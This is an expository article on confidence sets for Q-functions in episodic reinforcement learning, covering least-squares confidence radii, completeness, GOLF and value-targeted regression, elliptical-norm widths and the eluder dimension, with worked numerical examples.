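# Confidence sets for Q-functions in episodic reinforcement learning: weighted least squares, optimistic and pessimistic bounds, and regret

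## Episodic learning, Q-functions and regression on estimated targets

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward over a sequence of decisions. Many of these agents estimate a Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state. When there are too many states to visit one by one, the agent has to generalise, usually by regression, which searches a set of candidate functions for the one that best fits past experience. The fitted function will be wrong to some degree, and an agent with a rough estimate of this error across states and actions can explore where the error may be large. A confidence set contains every candidate function that remains plausible given the data, and so provides upper and lower bounds on the true Q-function.

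### The episodic model

The usual setting is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent plays K episodes of H steps each. At step h it sees a state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward rₕ, and the environment then draws the next state s′ from a distribution that depends only on s, a and h. The rewards may also depend on h, and the agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, as in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) and *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Gu, 2023). Other authors allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so values can reach H. Dividing their regret bounds by H puts them on the same scale.

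A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step. Its value function Vₕ^π(s) is the expected total reward from step h onwards when the agent is in state s and follows π. Its Q-function Qₕ^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. Vₕ* and Qₕ* denote the best values any policy can achieve, and Vₕ*(s) is the maximum of Qₕ*(s,a) over actions. The policy that always takes an action with the largest Qₕ* achieves these values in every state and at every step, so an agent that knows Q* can act optimally without knowing anything else about its environment.

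In an example with H = 2, every episode starts in state A. Going left gives a reward of 0.2 and leads to state B. Going right gives no reward and leads to state C with probability 3/4 and to B with probability 1/4. At step 2, the better of two actions gives 0.3 in B and 0.8 in C, while the worse one gives 0.1 in B and 0 in C. Hence V₂*(B) = 0.3 and V₂*(C) = 0.8. At step 1, Q₁*(A, left) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and Q₁*(A, right) = 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.675, so going right is optimal.

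That calculation is an instance of the Bellman equation,

Qₕ*(s,a) = E[ rₕ + Vₕ₊₁*(s′) | s, a ],

with the value after the last step set to zero. The right-hand side makes sense for any function V of the next state, not only for the optimal one. The result, (TₕV)(s,a) = E[ rₕ + V(s′) | s, a ], is the Bellman backup of V. It turns a guess about the value of step h+1 into a guess about the Q-function of step h.

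Regret measures how much the agent loses by having to learn. It is the sum over the K episodes of V₁*(s₁) − V₁^π(s₁), where s₁ is the episode's first state and π is the policy the agent used in that episode. In the example, an agent that always goes left and plays step 2 perfectly loses 0.175 per episode, or 175 over a thousand episodes. Its regret grows in proportion to K because it never improves. Regret bounds in this field typically grow like √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

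### Why acting on upper bounds makes an agent explore

Suppose the agent has gone right five times and, by bad luck, reached C only once. Its average return is 0.4 from going right and 0.5 from going left. If it always picks the action with the higher average, it will keep going left and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Random experimentation can correct this here, but it fails over longer horizons. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate this with a "combination lock", a chain of states in which one action moves forward, the other ends the episode, and the only reward is at the end. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the reward with probability 2^−H, about one in a million for H = 20.

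Optimism means choosing the action with the highest upper bound on its value instead of the highest estimate. With only five visits, the upper bound for going right might be 0.7 and the one for going left 0.55, so the agent goes right again. If the bounds lie above Q* everywhere, the bound at the chosen action is at least V*. A disappointing episode therefore means that some bound along the way was far too high, and the episode provides data for lowering it. In the combination lock, an agent that starts with a bound of 1 on every untried action and knows that the dynamics are deterministic fails at most H times, since each failure rules out one wrong action. This reasoning requires bounds that are valid and not too loose.

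### Function classes, realisability and completeness

When the number of states S and the number of actions A are both small, the agent can keep a separate estimate for every entry in a table. Steier (2026), summarising the literature in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the best achievable regret as order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, when the reward at each step is at most 1. It is therefore of order √(SAHK) when the total reward for an episode is at most 1. If a state consists of thirty yes-or-no features, there are about a billion states. With two actions and ten steps, the second bound is then uninformative until K passes 21 billion, because regret can never exceed K. The lower bound has the same form, so a better algorithm does not help unless the problem has structure to exploit. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement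 Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that the agent never visits most states even once.

The solution is to restrict the search to a function class F, with one set Fₕ of candidate Q-functions per step. If the class is finite, its size N measures how much there is to learn. For an infinite class, N is the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within a small distance ε of one of them at every state-action pair. According to *VOQL* (Agarwal, Jin and Zhang, 2022), the class of functions that are linear in d features, with weights of norm at most B, has a covering number whose logarithm is of order d log(B/ε). The guarantees depend on the logarithm of N, so a very large class can still be manageable.

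Realisability, the natural assumption that F contains Q*, is not enough here, although the analogous assumption is enough in ordinary supervised learning. Foster and Rakhlin present a result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues in which the agent has only two actions and knows that the true environment is one of S candidates, yet every algorithm has regret of order √(min(S, 2^H)·K), or of order K if that is smaller. Weisz and colleagues show that even knowing that Q* is linear in d known features leaves regret exponential in the smaller of d and H, capped at K. A simple Q* is of little use in these examples because the agent cannot obtain accurate values of it even at a few states.

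Most regression-based guarantees therefore assume completeness, meaning that the class also contains the Bellman backups that arise as the algorithm runs. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) traces the assumption to a 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration by Munos and Szepesvári. For years it was unclear whether learning from a fixed dataset required completeness. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Chen and Jiang conjectured that realisability was too weak, but called the necessity of completeness "still a mystery". Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that realisability is insufficient in that setting, even when the data cover the relevant states well. Their result does not show that completeness is necessary, because other structural assumptions might suffice.

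The assumption has weaker and stronger forms. In a weaker form, Fₕ must contain the backup of every function in Fₕ₊₁. Li (2025) points out in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function to a complete class can then break completeness. For example, the pair is complete if F₂ contains only Q₂* and F₁ only Q₁*, but if another function is added to F₂, its backup will usually be missing from F₁. Trying a richer model when the current one fits poorly, as is usually advised, can therefore backfire. Agarwal and colleagues, and later Zhao and colleagues, make the stronger assumption that Fₕ contains the backup of every function V with values in [0,1], and also the expected square of rₕ + V(s′), which they use to estimate variances. They need this because their algorithms add an error allowance to each fitted function, and the sum may not belong to the original class. Enlarging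 Fₕ cannot violate this stronger assumption, but the assumption is demanding. If every state-action pair led deterministically to a different next state, the backups would include practically every function, and the class could not be small.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the nature of completeness as "still a topic of debate". In its favour, they note that someone who can list a modest number of possible environments can build an approximately complete class by repeatedly adding backups, without making the class much larger. Steier observes, however, that one can rarely verify completeness in advance for a given class and environment. Completeness can be relaxed so that the backups lie in the class only up to an error ε, which affects the regret.

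One family of environments satisfies completeness by construction, and it serves as the standard test case for the whole theory. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a known vector φ(s,a) of d features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in it:

E[rₕ | s,a] = ⟨φ(s,a), θₕ⟩ and Pₕ(s′ | s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), μₕ(s′)⟩,

where the agent knows neither θₕ nor μₕ. Substituting these into the backup gives (TₕV)(s,a) = ⟨φ(s,a), θₕ + Σ μₕ(s′)V(s′)⟩, with the sum running over next states. Whatever V is, its backup is a linear function of the features, so the class of linear functions with suitably bounded weights contains it. The ordinary table is the special case with one feature per state-action pair, d = SA. The model is still a strong assumption on the dynamics. Jin and colleagues show that it is hard to weaken, though: under mild conditions on the features,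 the linear class contains the backups for all policies only if the transitions are themselves linear.

### Fitted value iteration

With a class in hand, the agent can imitate the Bellman equation by regression. Fitted value iteration works backwards through the steps, because the value of step h depends on the value of step h+1:

1. Set the estimated value after the last step, V̂ at H+1, to zero.
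2. For h = H, H−1, …, 1, give each past episode's pair (sₕ, aₕ) the label rₕ + V̂ₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁), which is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the state that came next.
3. Let Q̂ₕ be the function in Fₕ with the smallest sum of squared differences from these labels, and let V̂ₕ(s) be its maximum over actions.

The agent then plays an episode, choosing at each step the action with the largest Q̂ₕ, adds the new data and starts fitting again from step H. Jin and colleagues' algorithm does this for linear MDPs, and adds a bonus to each fit to allow for regression error, so that the result is an upper bound on Q*. It was the first method for linear MDPs whose running time and data requirements were both polynomial in d and H without a simulator or further assumptions.

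Regression works because noise averages out. For a fixed function V, the noise is the label rₕ + V(s′) minus its mean (TₕV)(s,a). In the example, with V = V₂*, going right produces the label 0.8 with probability 3/4 and 0.3 otherwise. The mean is 0.675, so the noise is +0.125 or −0.375, and it averages to zero. The data points are not independent, since earlier results affect the agent's later choices. But however the agent reached (s,a), the distribution of the next state depends only on (s,a), so the expected noise given the whole past is still zero. The running total of such noise is therefore a martingale, and many inequalities for independent data have counterparts for martingales.

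These inequalities are high-probability bounds, meaning that an error stays below a certain margin with probability at least 1 − δ over the randomness in the data. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality, by which the average of n independent draws from [0,1] lies within √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) of its mean. For a thousand draws and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. By the union bound, N such statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ if each fails with probability at most δ/N. A million statements then need a margin of 0.094, only about twice as wide. The margin depends on N only through log N, so log N is used to measure the difficulty of a class of size N.

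In fitted value iteration, the function V in the label is an estimate, V̂ₕ₊₁, which is neither fixed nor correct. The regression at step h therefore estimates the backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ rather than Qₕ*. If the agent in the example values state C at 0.9 instead of 0.8, its estimate for going right tends to 0.75 instead of 0.675, however many episodes it plays with that label. The largest error of Q̂ₕ is at most the largest error of its own regression plus the largest error of V̂ₕ₊₁, so twenty regressions that are each off by at most 0.01 everywhere can leave an error of 0.2 at the first step. Without completeness, the target of the regression may also lie outside the class, and then no amount of data brings the fit to it. Jiang and Xie recall a 1996 example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, for problems without a fixed last step, in which repeated regression of this kind can diverge even with unlimited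 data, exact minimisation, and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true Q-function of the policy under study. With only H regressions, the error cannot grow without bound, but the target can still lie outside the class at every step.

The other difficulty is that the agent computes V̂ₕ₊₁ from the same episodes that supply the next states for its labels. The noise has mean zero for a function chosen before the data arrive, but V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the data, so its noise need not have mean zero. As an extreme example, suppose the next state is equally likely to be any of a billion states, rewards are zero, and the agent has seen a thousand next states. A function equal to 1 on exactly those states and 0 elsewhere makes every label 1, although its mean over the next-state distribution is at most one in a million.

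Jin and colleagues deal with this by proving their bound for every value function the algorithm could produce. The union bound keeps the error margin manageable as long as these functions have a small covering number. Because the value functions include the bonus, their covering number also depends on N_b, the covering number of the class of possible bonuses. In a linear MDP the bonus depends on a d-by-d matrix, so log N_b is of order d², while log N is of order d. Error margins grow with the square root of these logarithms, so the margin on each regression is of order d, instead of the √d that a value function fixed in advance would have given.

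## Building a confidence set from a least-squares fit

Fitted value iteration produces one function per step but no measure of that function's error. The usual remedy comes from *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013), which studies bandit problems, where the agent picks an action, sees a noisy reward and starts afresh. The argument is easier to follow in this setting because there is no next state, so the labels do not depend on any estimate.

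### From squared error to a squared radius

Suppose the agent has inputs z₁, …, zₙ and labels yᵢ = m(zᵢ) + ξᵢ. Here m is the unknown target, and the noise ξᵢ has mean zero given everything that happened before the agent saw yᵢ. The class F has N members, and m is one of them. Let L(f) be the sum of (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the data, and let f̂ be the function in F with the smallest L. Expanding the squares gives, for any f,

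L(f) − L(m) = Σ (f(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ))² − 2 Σ (f(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ)) ξᵢ.

Since m belongs to the class, f̂ fits the data at least as well as m does, so L(f̂) − L(m) is at most zero. Therefore

Σ (f̂(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ))² ≤ 2 Σ (f̂(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ)) ξᵢ.

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the fit and the target, measured on the data. The right-hand side is twice the cross-term between the fit's errors and the noise. The fit can therefore be far from the target only if its errors happen to correlate with the noise.

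For a single function f chosen before the data arrive, this is unlikely. To bound the probability, Russo and Van Roy assume that the noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter η, meaning that E[exp(λξᵢ)] ≤ exp(λ²η²/2) for every λ. Roughly, the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation η. Any mean-zero noise that stays within an interval of length 1 satisfies this condition with η = 1/2.

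Write Δᵢ for f(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ) and consider the running product of the factors exp(2λΔᵢξᵢ − 2λ²η²Δᵢ²). By the sub-Gaussian assumption each factor has conditional mean at most 1, however the agent chose zᵢ. The product therefore starts at 1 and never grows in expectation, and such a process has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Taking logarithms and setting λ = 1/(4η²) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

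2 Σ Δᵢξᵢ ≤ ½ Σ Δᵢ² + 4η² log(1/δ) for every n at once.

The fit f̂ is not a function chosen in advance, because the agent selects it for how well it matches noisy labels. This is where the union bound comes in. With δ/N in place of δ, the inequality holds for all N functions together, and hence for whichever one turns out to be the fit. Substituting it into the bound on the squared distance cancels half of the left-hand side and leaves

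Σ (f̂(zᵢ) − m(zᵢ))² ≤ 8η² log(N/δ) = β².

The confidence set consists of every f in F whose total squared difference from f̂ on the data is at most β². With probability at least 1 − δ it contains m after every observation, so the agent can stop or change its behaviour at any time without invalidating the guarantee. (Russo and Van Roy use the letter β for the squared radius; here β is the radius itself.)

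With 1,000 functions, δ = 0.01 and η = 1/2, the squared radius is 8 × 0.25 × log(100,000), or about 23. If the agent has visited a single pair z 2,300 times, any f in the set satisfies 2,300 × (f(z) − f̂(z))² ≤ 23, so its value there is within 0.1 of the fit. An accuracy of 0.01 would take 230,000 visits. A class of a million functions would raise the squared radius only to 37. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 2,300 labels is within 0.034 of its mean with the same probability. The confidence set is about three times as wide, partly because of its constants and partly because its guarantee covers a thousand functions and every sample size.

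Those 2,300 visits constrain the functions at only one state-action pair. Two functions in the set can agree there and still differ by 1 at a pair the agent has never tried, unless the structure of the class rules this out. A linear class often does, because the set is an ellipsoid of weight vectors and each observation shrinks it along the observed feature direction. This also narrows the predictions for other actions whose features have a component along that direction.

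For an infinite class, Russo and Van Roy apply the union bound to a finite cover, in which every function has a neighbour within α. Moving from a function to its neighbour changes the squared errors slightly, and this adds a term to the squared radius:

β² = 8η² log(N/δ) + 2αn(8C + √(8η² log(4n²/δ))),

where N is now the covering number at scale α and the functions take values in [0,C]. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − 2δ, because the noise must also stay below a certain size throughout. With C = 1 and the other numbers as before, α = 0.001 would add 67 to the squared radius, which is far more than the main term. Setting α = 1/n² adds about 0.01. The finer cover has more members, but for a linear class log N grows only in proportion to log(1/α), so the price is small.

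*Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits* (Dey, Bhore and Ghosh, 2026) uses this confidence set unchanged for an agent that overweights rare outcomes, as people tend to. This is possible because, when the noise distribution is known, the agent only has to learn the mean reward.

### What the set contains when the labels are estimates

Applied to fitted value iteration, the same recipe gives one set for each step, centred on the fit Q̂ₕ:

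Cₕ = { f ∈ Fₕ : Σ (f(sₕ,aₕ) − Q̂ₕ(sₕ,aₕ))² ≤ β² }, summed over past episodes.

The target here is the backup TₕV̂ₕ₊₁, which lies in Fₕ by completeness. If β is large enough to account for how the labels are generated, the target also lies in Cₕ by the argument above. That argument does not establish that Qₕ* lies in Cₕ.

In the two-step example, valuing state C at 0.9 moved the estimate for going right from 0.675 to 0.75. Suppose the fit has converged to 0.75 and β² is 23. The true value is 0.075 lower, and 0.075² × n exceeds 23 once n passes about 4,100. The set then excludes Q₁*, and more data of the same kind will not change that.

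The set is still useful because backups preserve order. If V̂ₕ₊₁ is at least Vₕ₊₁* in every state, its backup is at least Qₕ* at every state-action pair, as 0.75 is above 0.675. Any upper bound on the backup is then also an upper bound on Qₕ*, so the agent can compute upper bounds backwards from the last step. But the set itself covers only the error of one regression, not the errors carried over from later steps.

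The noise parameter also increases. A reward and an estimated next value can each be as large as 1, so Foster and Rakhlin let the labels range over [0,2]. Noise within an interval of length 2 has η = 1, which quadruples the squared radius in the worked case from 23 to 92.

### The cost of labels that depend on the data

The derivation requires noise with mean zero. The noise in labels built from V̂ₕ₊₁ may not have mean zero, because V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the same data. The union bound over functions f at step h does not fix this, because the dependence is in the labels.

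A second union bound, over every value function the algorithm could produce, fixes this problem. With N_V possible value functions, the union bound runs over N × N_V combinations of a function and a set of labels, and the squared radius becomes 8η² log(N·N_V/δ). Foster and Rakhlin prove their version in this form and extend it to infinite classes by covering both the function class and the set of value functions. Replacing a value function with its nearest neighbour in the cover changes each label only slightly, so a fine cover adds only a constant to the squared error.

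How much this increases the squared radius depends on the number of value functions, N_V. If each value function is the maximum over actions of some function in Fₕ₊₁, then N_V is at most N. In the worked case, with η still equal to 1/2, the squared radius rises from 23 to 37. An algorithm that adds a bonus before taking the maximum can produce up to N × N_b value functions, where N_b is the number of possible bonuses. With a million possible bonuses, the squared radius is 64.

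For linear MDPs the bonuses dominate. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, LSVI-UCB, only ever uses value functions of the form

V(s) = min{ maxₐ [ ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩ + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s,a)) ], 1 },

after rescaling rewards so that values stay below 1. The matrix Λ, which records the feature directions seen so far, is what raises the radius from order √d to order d. With d = 100 and logarithms ignored, the radius is ten times as large, and the agent needs a hundred times as many visits for the same accuracy. The radius β also appears inside the class whose size determines it. This circularity is harmless because the log covering number depends on β only logarithmically.

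Using a small class of value functions still helps, because it lets Jin and colleagues obtain a radius that does not depend on the number of states. They need accurate expected next values only for functions V in this class. They do not need accurate transition probabilities, which no finite amount of data could determine if the state space is large enough.

Outside the linear case the bonus can be much more complicated. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) analyses F-LSVI, an algorithm for general function classes. Its bonus at a state-action pair measures how far members of the confidence set can differ there, so it depends on every past data point. If n data points were needed to specify a bonus, log N_b could grow in proportion to n. The squared radius would then grow as fast as the data, and the estimate at a frequently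 visited pair would never become more precise. F-LSVI avoids this by computing the bonus from a small subsample of influential points. Each of these points can still be any state-action pair, so the covering number of the state-action space enters the radius. According to the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, this covering number appears in the leading term of F-LSVI's regret, along with an extra factor from the eluder dimension, which measures how often functions that nearly agree on past data can still differ substantially at a new point.

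The same kind of penalty arises with other function classes. *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which treats kernel methods and neural networks, covers the class of value functions with the bonus included. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also covers its value functions, but it leaves out of the cover an unknown matrix that enters every value function, because that matrix stays the same throughout.

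### Value-targeted regression

The second union bound is unnecessary if the agent labels each episode's transitions with the value estimate it had before the episode and never revises those labels. The value function is then fixed before the next state is drawn, so the noise has mean zero without further argument.

This creates another problem for a regression that fits Q-functions directly. If the agent valued C at 0.9 in one episode and at 0.8 in a later one, the labels average 0.75 in the first and 0.675 in the second. A function of only the state and action cannot match both averages, so the fit would fall between them. Fitted value iteration recomputes all its labels for this reason.

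A model of the environment can match both. Let p be the probability that going right leads to C, and let B have value 0.3. When the agent values C at 0.9, the model predicts an average next value of 0.3 + 0.6p, and when it values C at 0.8, the prediction is 0.3 + 0.5p. At p = 3/4 these are 0.75 and 0.675, so labels from both episodes help to estimate the same number. This is value-targeted regression, the method of Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*. Each candidate is a transition model P, and the fit P̂ minimises the total squared difference between the next value that the model predicts and the value of the state that actually came next. The confidence set is

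{ P : Σ (E_P[V̂ⱼ(s′) | s,a] − E_P̂[V̂ⱼ(s′) | s,a])² ≤ β² },

where V̂ⱼ is the value estimate from episode j, in which the transition took place. In effect the value function has become part of the regression's input. The set contains the true model with high probability as long as the candidates include it, and the agent plans with whichever model in the set promises the highest value from the initial state.

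Ayoub and colleagues took their construction from Osband and Van Roy (2014), who built least-squares sets for rewards and transitions in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. In value-targeted regression, however, the model has to predict the value of the next state rather than the next state itself. If B and C had the same value, a transition from A would give no information about p, but p would not affect the agent's decisions either. Ayoub and colleagues see this as an advantage, since modelling irrelevant detail uses up data. In their experiments, the method was competitive when combined with optimism but did worse than ordinary model estimation when combined with random exploration. They also point out that MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games, trains its model on values and does well without sophisticated exploration, which suggests that some environments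 do not require it.

The drawback is that the agent has to start with a manageable set of transition models that includes the true one. In an environment with rich observations, such a set can be harder to supply than a set of Q-functions.

### A set of whole Q-functions

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, keep Q-functions but change what counts as a candidate. In their algorithm GOLF, short for "Global Optimism based on Local Fitting", a candidate is a complete sequence f = (f₁, …, f_H) with one function per step, and each candidate supplies its own labels. Let Lₕ(g, fₕ₊₁) be the total squared difference between g(sₕ,aₕ) and the labels rₕ + maxₐ fₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁,a). The confidence set is

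B = { f ∈ F : Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) ≤ min over g ∈ Fₕ of Lₕ(g, fₕ₊₁) + β², for every h }.

The condition requires fₕ to predict the labels computed from fₕ₊₁ almost as well as the best function in the class does. Ordinary fitted value iteration uses the best function itself. The condition tests the Bellman error fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁, where Tₕfₕ₊₁ is the backup of the value function maxₐ fₕ₊₁.

Subtracting the minimum removes the loss caused by noise in the labels. For example, a wrong candidate might assign 0.5 to going right and value both B and C at 0.5. Its labels for going right are then always 0.5, so its loss at step 1 is zero. The labels from Q* are 0.8 or 0.3, with variance 0.047, so its expected loss is about 47 after 1,000 visits. A test on the raw loss would reject Q* and keep the wrong candidate. But no function g can predict the labels from Q* much better than Q₁* does, so subtracting the minimum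 leaves Q* with an excess close to zero. The wrong candidate still passes at step 1, because its value for going right matches its own labels, but it fails at step 2, because its values for B and C do not match the rewards.

The proof that B contains Q* needs only the one-function inequality from the start of this section. The labels for Q* use V*, which does not depend on the data, and their mean is Qₕ*. So for each g in Fₕ, with high probability, the loss of Qₕ* exceeds that of g by at most 4η² log(1/δ). A union bound over g and over the H steps shows that Q* passes every test if β² is at least 4η² log(NH/δ). With 1,000 functions per step, H = 2, δ = 0.01 and η = 1/2, this threshold is about 12. This part of the argument requires F to contain Q* but does not use completeness.

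Completeness matters for showing that the other members of B are nearly consistent. If Tₕfₕ₊₁ lies in Fₕ, it is one of the functions g in the minimum, so the loss of fₕ exceeds that of Tₕfₕ₊₁ by at most β². The one-function inequality, with Tₕfₕ₊₁ as the target, turns this into a bound on the Bellman error over the data:

Σ (fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁)² ≤ 2β² + 8η² log(N²H/δ).

The candidate the agent picks depends on the data, so a union bound over labels is still necessary. But the labels come from functions in Fₕ₊₁ with no bonus added, so the union bound only has to cover N² pairs of functions per step, and not the bonus class. For a linear class, the radius is therefore of order √d, compared with d for LSVI-UCB.

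Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi state their result with the minimum taken over a separate helper class G, so only G has to contain the backups of functions in F. This makes a failure of completeness easier to address, because enlarging G, unlike enlarging F, creates no new backups to contain. It does increase the log covering number. *Eluder dimension* (2026) generalises the algorithm to other loss functions, with GOLF as the special case for squared loss.

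### Joint optimisation or one step at a time

GOLF chooses the candidate in its set with the largest value at the initial state, maxₐ f₁(s₁,a), and follows that candidate's greedy policy. Since Q* is in the set, the chosen value is at least V₁*(s₁). The candidate may underestimate Q* at other states, but optimism at the initial state is enough to bound the regret in terms of Bellman errors along the path the agent takes.

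Finding that candidate is the hard part because all H functions have to be chosen together. Changing fₕ₊₁ changes both the labels for fₕ and the minimum that fₕ has to approach. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi acknowledge that the problem has no efficient solution in general. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) describes it as a multi-level optimisation, in which the solution of one problem determines the constraints of another, and assumes an oracle that can solve it. Its algorithm reduces the number of oracle calls from order K to roughly d²H, where d here is a dimension of the problem, and keeps the same regret bound. This helps when each call takes a lot of computation, provided that the call can be carried out at all.

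The earlier algorithm OLIVE, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi also analyse, does not require completeness. It eliminates whole Q-functions whose average Bellman error is large. Noise cancels in an average, so OLIVE has no variance to subtract and does not need the class to contain any backups. However, it needs fresh data for each round of elimination, and its guarantee requires more episodes than GOLF's and does not include a regret bound of order √K. Dropping completeness does not make the computation easier either, as OLIVE's planning problem is NP-hard in the worst case.

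LSVI-UCB, by contrast, solves H least-squares problems in sequence, each with an explicit solution. Jin and colleagues give its computation as order d²AK per time step, where A is the number of actions. The bonus turns each fit into an upper bound at every state-action pair, so the agent doesn't have to search the set. But the union bound must then also cover the bonus class, which in linear MDPs makes the regret √d times that of ELEANOR, the linear algorithm that GOLF generalises. Going by the leading terms alone, for d = 100 LSVI-UCB would need about a hundred times as many episodes as ELEANOR to guarantee the same average loss.

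Agarwal and colleagues consider the constrained optimisation impractical and keep the step-by-step regressions. Their algorithm weights the data by variance, and a finer analysis shows that the bonus class affects only a lower-order term in the regret bound.

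## From the set to an error bound at one state-action pair

A confidence set limits the total squared difference between each of its functions and the fit over all past data. But an agent that adds a bonus to its fit needs a limit on the error at a single state-action pair, which it may never have visited.

### The width

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the state-action pairs visited so far at some step, and give each data point a weight 1/σ̄ᵢ², which is larger when the label is less noisy. The weighted confidence set contains every f in F with

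Σ (f(zᵢ) − f̂(zᵢ))²/σ̄ᵢ² ≤ β²,

where f̂ is the weighted least-squares fit. Setting every σ̄ᵢ to 1 gives the unweighted set. Agarwal and colleagues define the squared width at a new pair z as

D²(z) = sup over f, g ∈ F of (f(z) − g(z))² / (λ + Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))²/σ̄ᵢ²),

where λ is a positive constant, usually 1. The width is large if two functions in the class can differ a lot at z while nearly agreeing on the data.

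The error bound follows in one step. Take any f in the confidence set and use f and f̂ as the two functions in the supremum. Their weighted squared difference on the data is at most β², so (f(z) − f̂(z))² is at most D²(z)(β² + λ), and hence

|f(z) − f̂(z)| ≤ D(z)·√(β² + λ).

The radius β accounts for the noise in the labels and the size of the class, and D(z) accounts for the position of z relative to the data. Once the weights are fixed, D does not depend on the labels, so the agent can compute its uncertainty about a pair without trying it.

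The simplest case is a table with values in [0,1], with λ = 1 and all weights equal to 1. If the agent has visited a cell n times, two functions that differ by x in that cell and agree everywhere else give the ratio x²/(1 + nx²), which is largest at x = 1. So D² = 1/(n+1), and 99 visits give D = 0.1. If each of those visits instead has σ̄² = 0.01, its weight is 100, so D² = 1/9,901 and D is about 0.01. With all weights equal to 1, the agent would need about 9,900 visits to reach the same width.

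For any other class with values in [0,1], n unweighted visits to a pair give a squared width of at most 1/(n+1), since data from other pairs can only increase the denominator. In the earlier case with 1,000 functions and a squared radius of 23, 2,300 visits give a width of at most 0.021. Multiplying by √24 gives an error bound of 0.10, which matches the direct calculation. Here λ loosens the bound only slightly, and it keeps the width finite at pairs about which the agent has no information.

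### The width for linear functions

In a linear class, f(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ B. The difference between two such functions is ⟨Δ, φ(z)⟩, where Δ is any vector of norm at most 2B. Scaling Δ up increases the ratio in the definition of D², so the supremum is attained at norm exactly 2B. There λ equals λ‖Δ‖²/(4B²), and the denominator becomes ΔᵀΛΔ with

Λ = (λ/4B²)·I + Σ φ(zᵢ)φ(zᵢ)ᵀ/σ̄ᵢ².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest value of ⟨Δ, φ(z)⟩²/(ΔᵀΛΔ) is φ(z)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(z). The width is therefore the elliptical norm of the feature vector,

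D(z) = √(φ(z)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(z)),

which is the expression that LSVI-UCB uses in its bonus.

For example, let d = 2, λ = 1 and B = 1/2, and suppose the agent has made 99 unweighted observations, all with features (1, 0). Then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The width is 0.1 at features (1, 0) and 1 at features (0, 1). At features (0.99, 0.1) it is 0.14, even though the agent has never tried a pair with those features.

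The elliptical norm can also be used to test whether the agent has enough data. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses it this way for environments with deterministic transitions where every policy has a linear Q-function. It calls a state-action pair covered if the pair's norm is below a threshold. In states where all actions are covered, the agent takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value, and in other states it tries an uncovered action. From each episode it keeps only the return that followed the last uncovered pair. The policy no longer changes in the states after that pair, so the recorded return stays valid when the agent changes its policy elsewhere.

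### The eluder dimension

Every visit to a pair reduces the width there, but the agent may keep arriving at new pairs where the width is still large. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandits, limits how many times this can happen. A pair z is ε-dependent on a sequence of pairs if any two functions in F whose squared differences on the sequence sum to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every pair is ε′-independent of the ones before it.

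*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* collects the known values. For a table, the dimension is at most the number of cells, because a repeated cell is always dependent on its earlier occurrence. It is of order d log(1/ε) for linear functions of d features and d² log(1/ε) for quadratic ones. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) gives explicit constants for the linear case: if weights and features have norm at most 1, the bound is about 4.75·d·log(3 + 12/ε²) + 1, which is 556 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. Generalised linear functions pass a linear function through an increasing curve, and their bound has an extra factor of r², where r is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its shallowest. According to a lower bound cited in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

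A small class can have a large eluder dimension. For example, a class on a million cells might contain the zero function and, for each cell, a function equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The logarithm of the class size is about 14, so the confidence set has a small radius. But observing zeros in 999,999 cells leaves the value in the last one undetermined, so the eluder dimension is a million. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) likewise treats class size and eluder dimension as separate quantities, with the first controlling the radius and the second controlling exploration.

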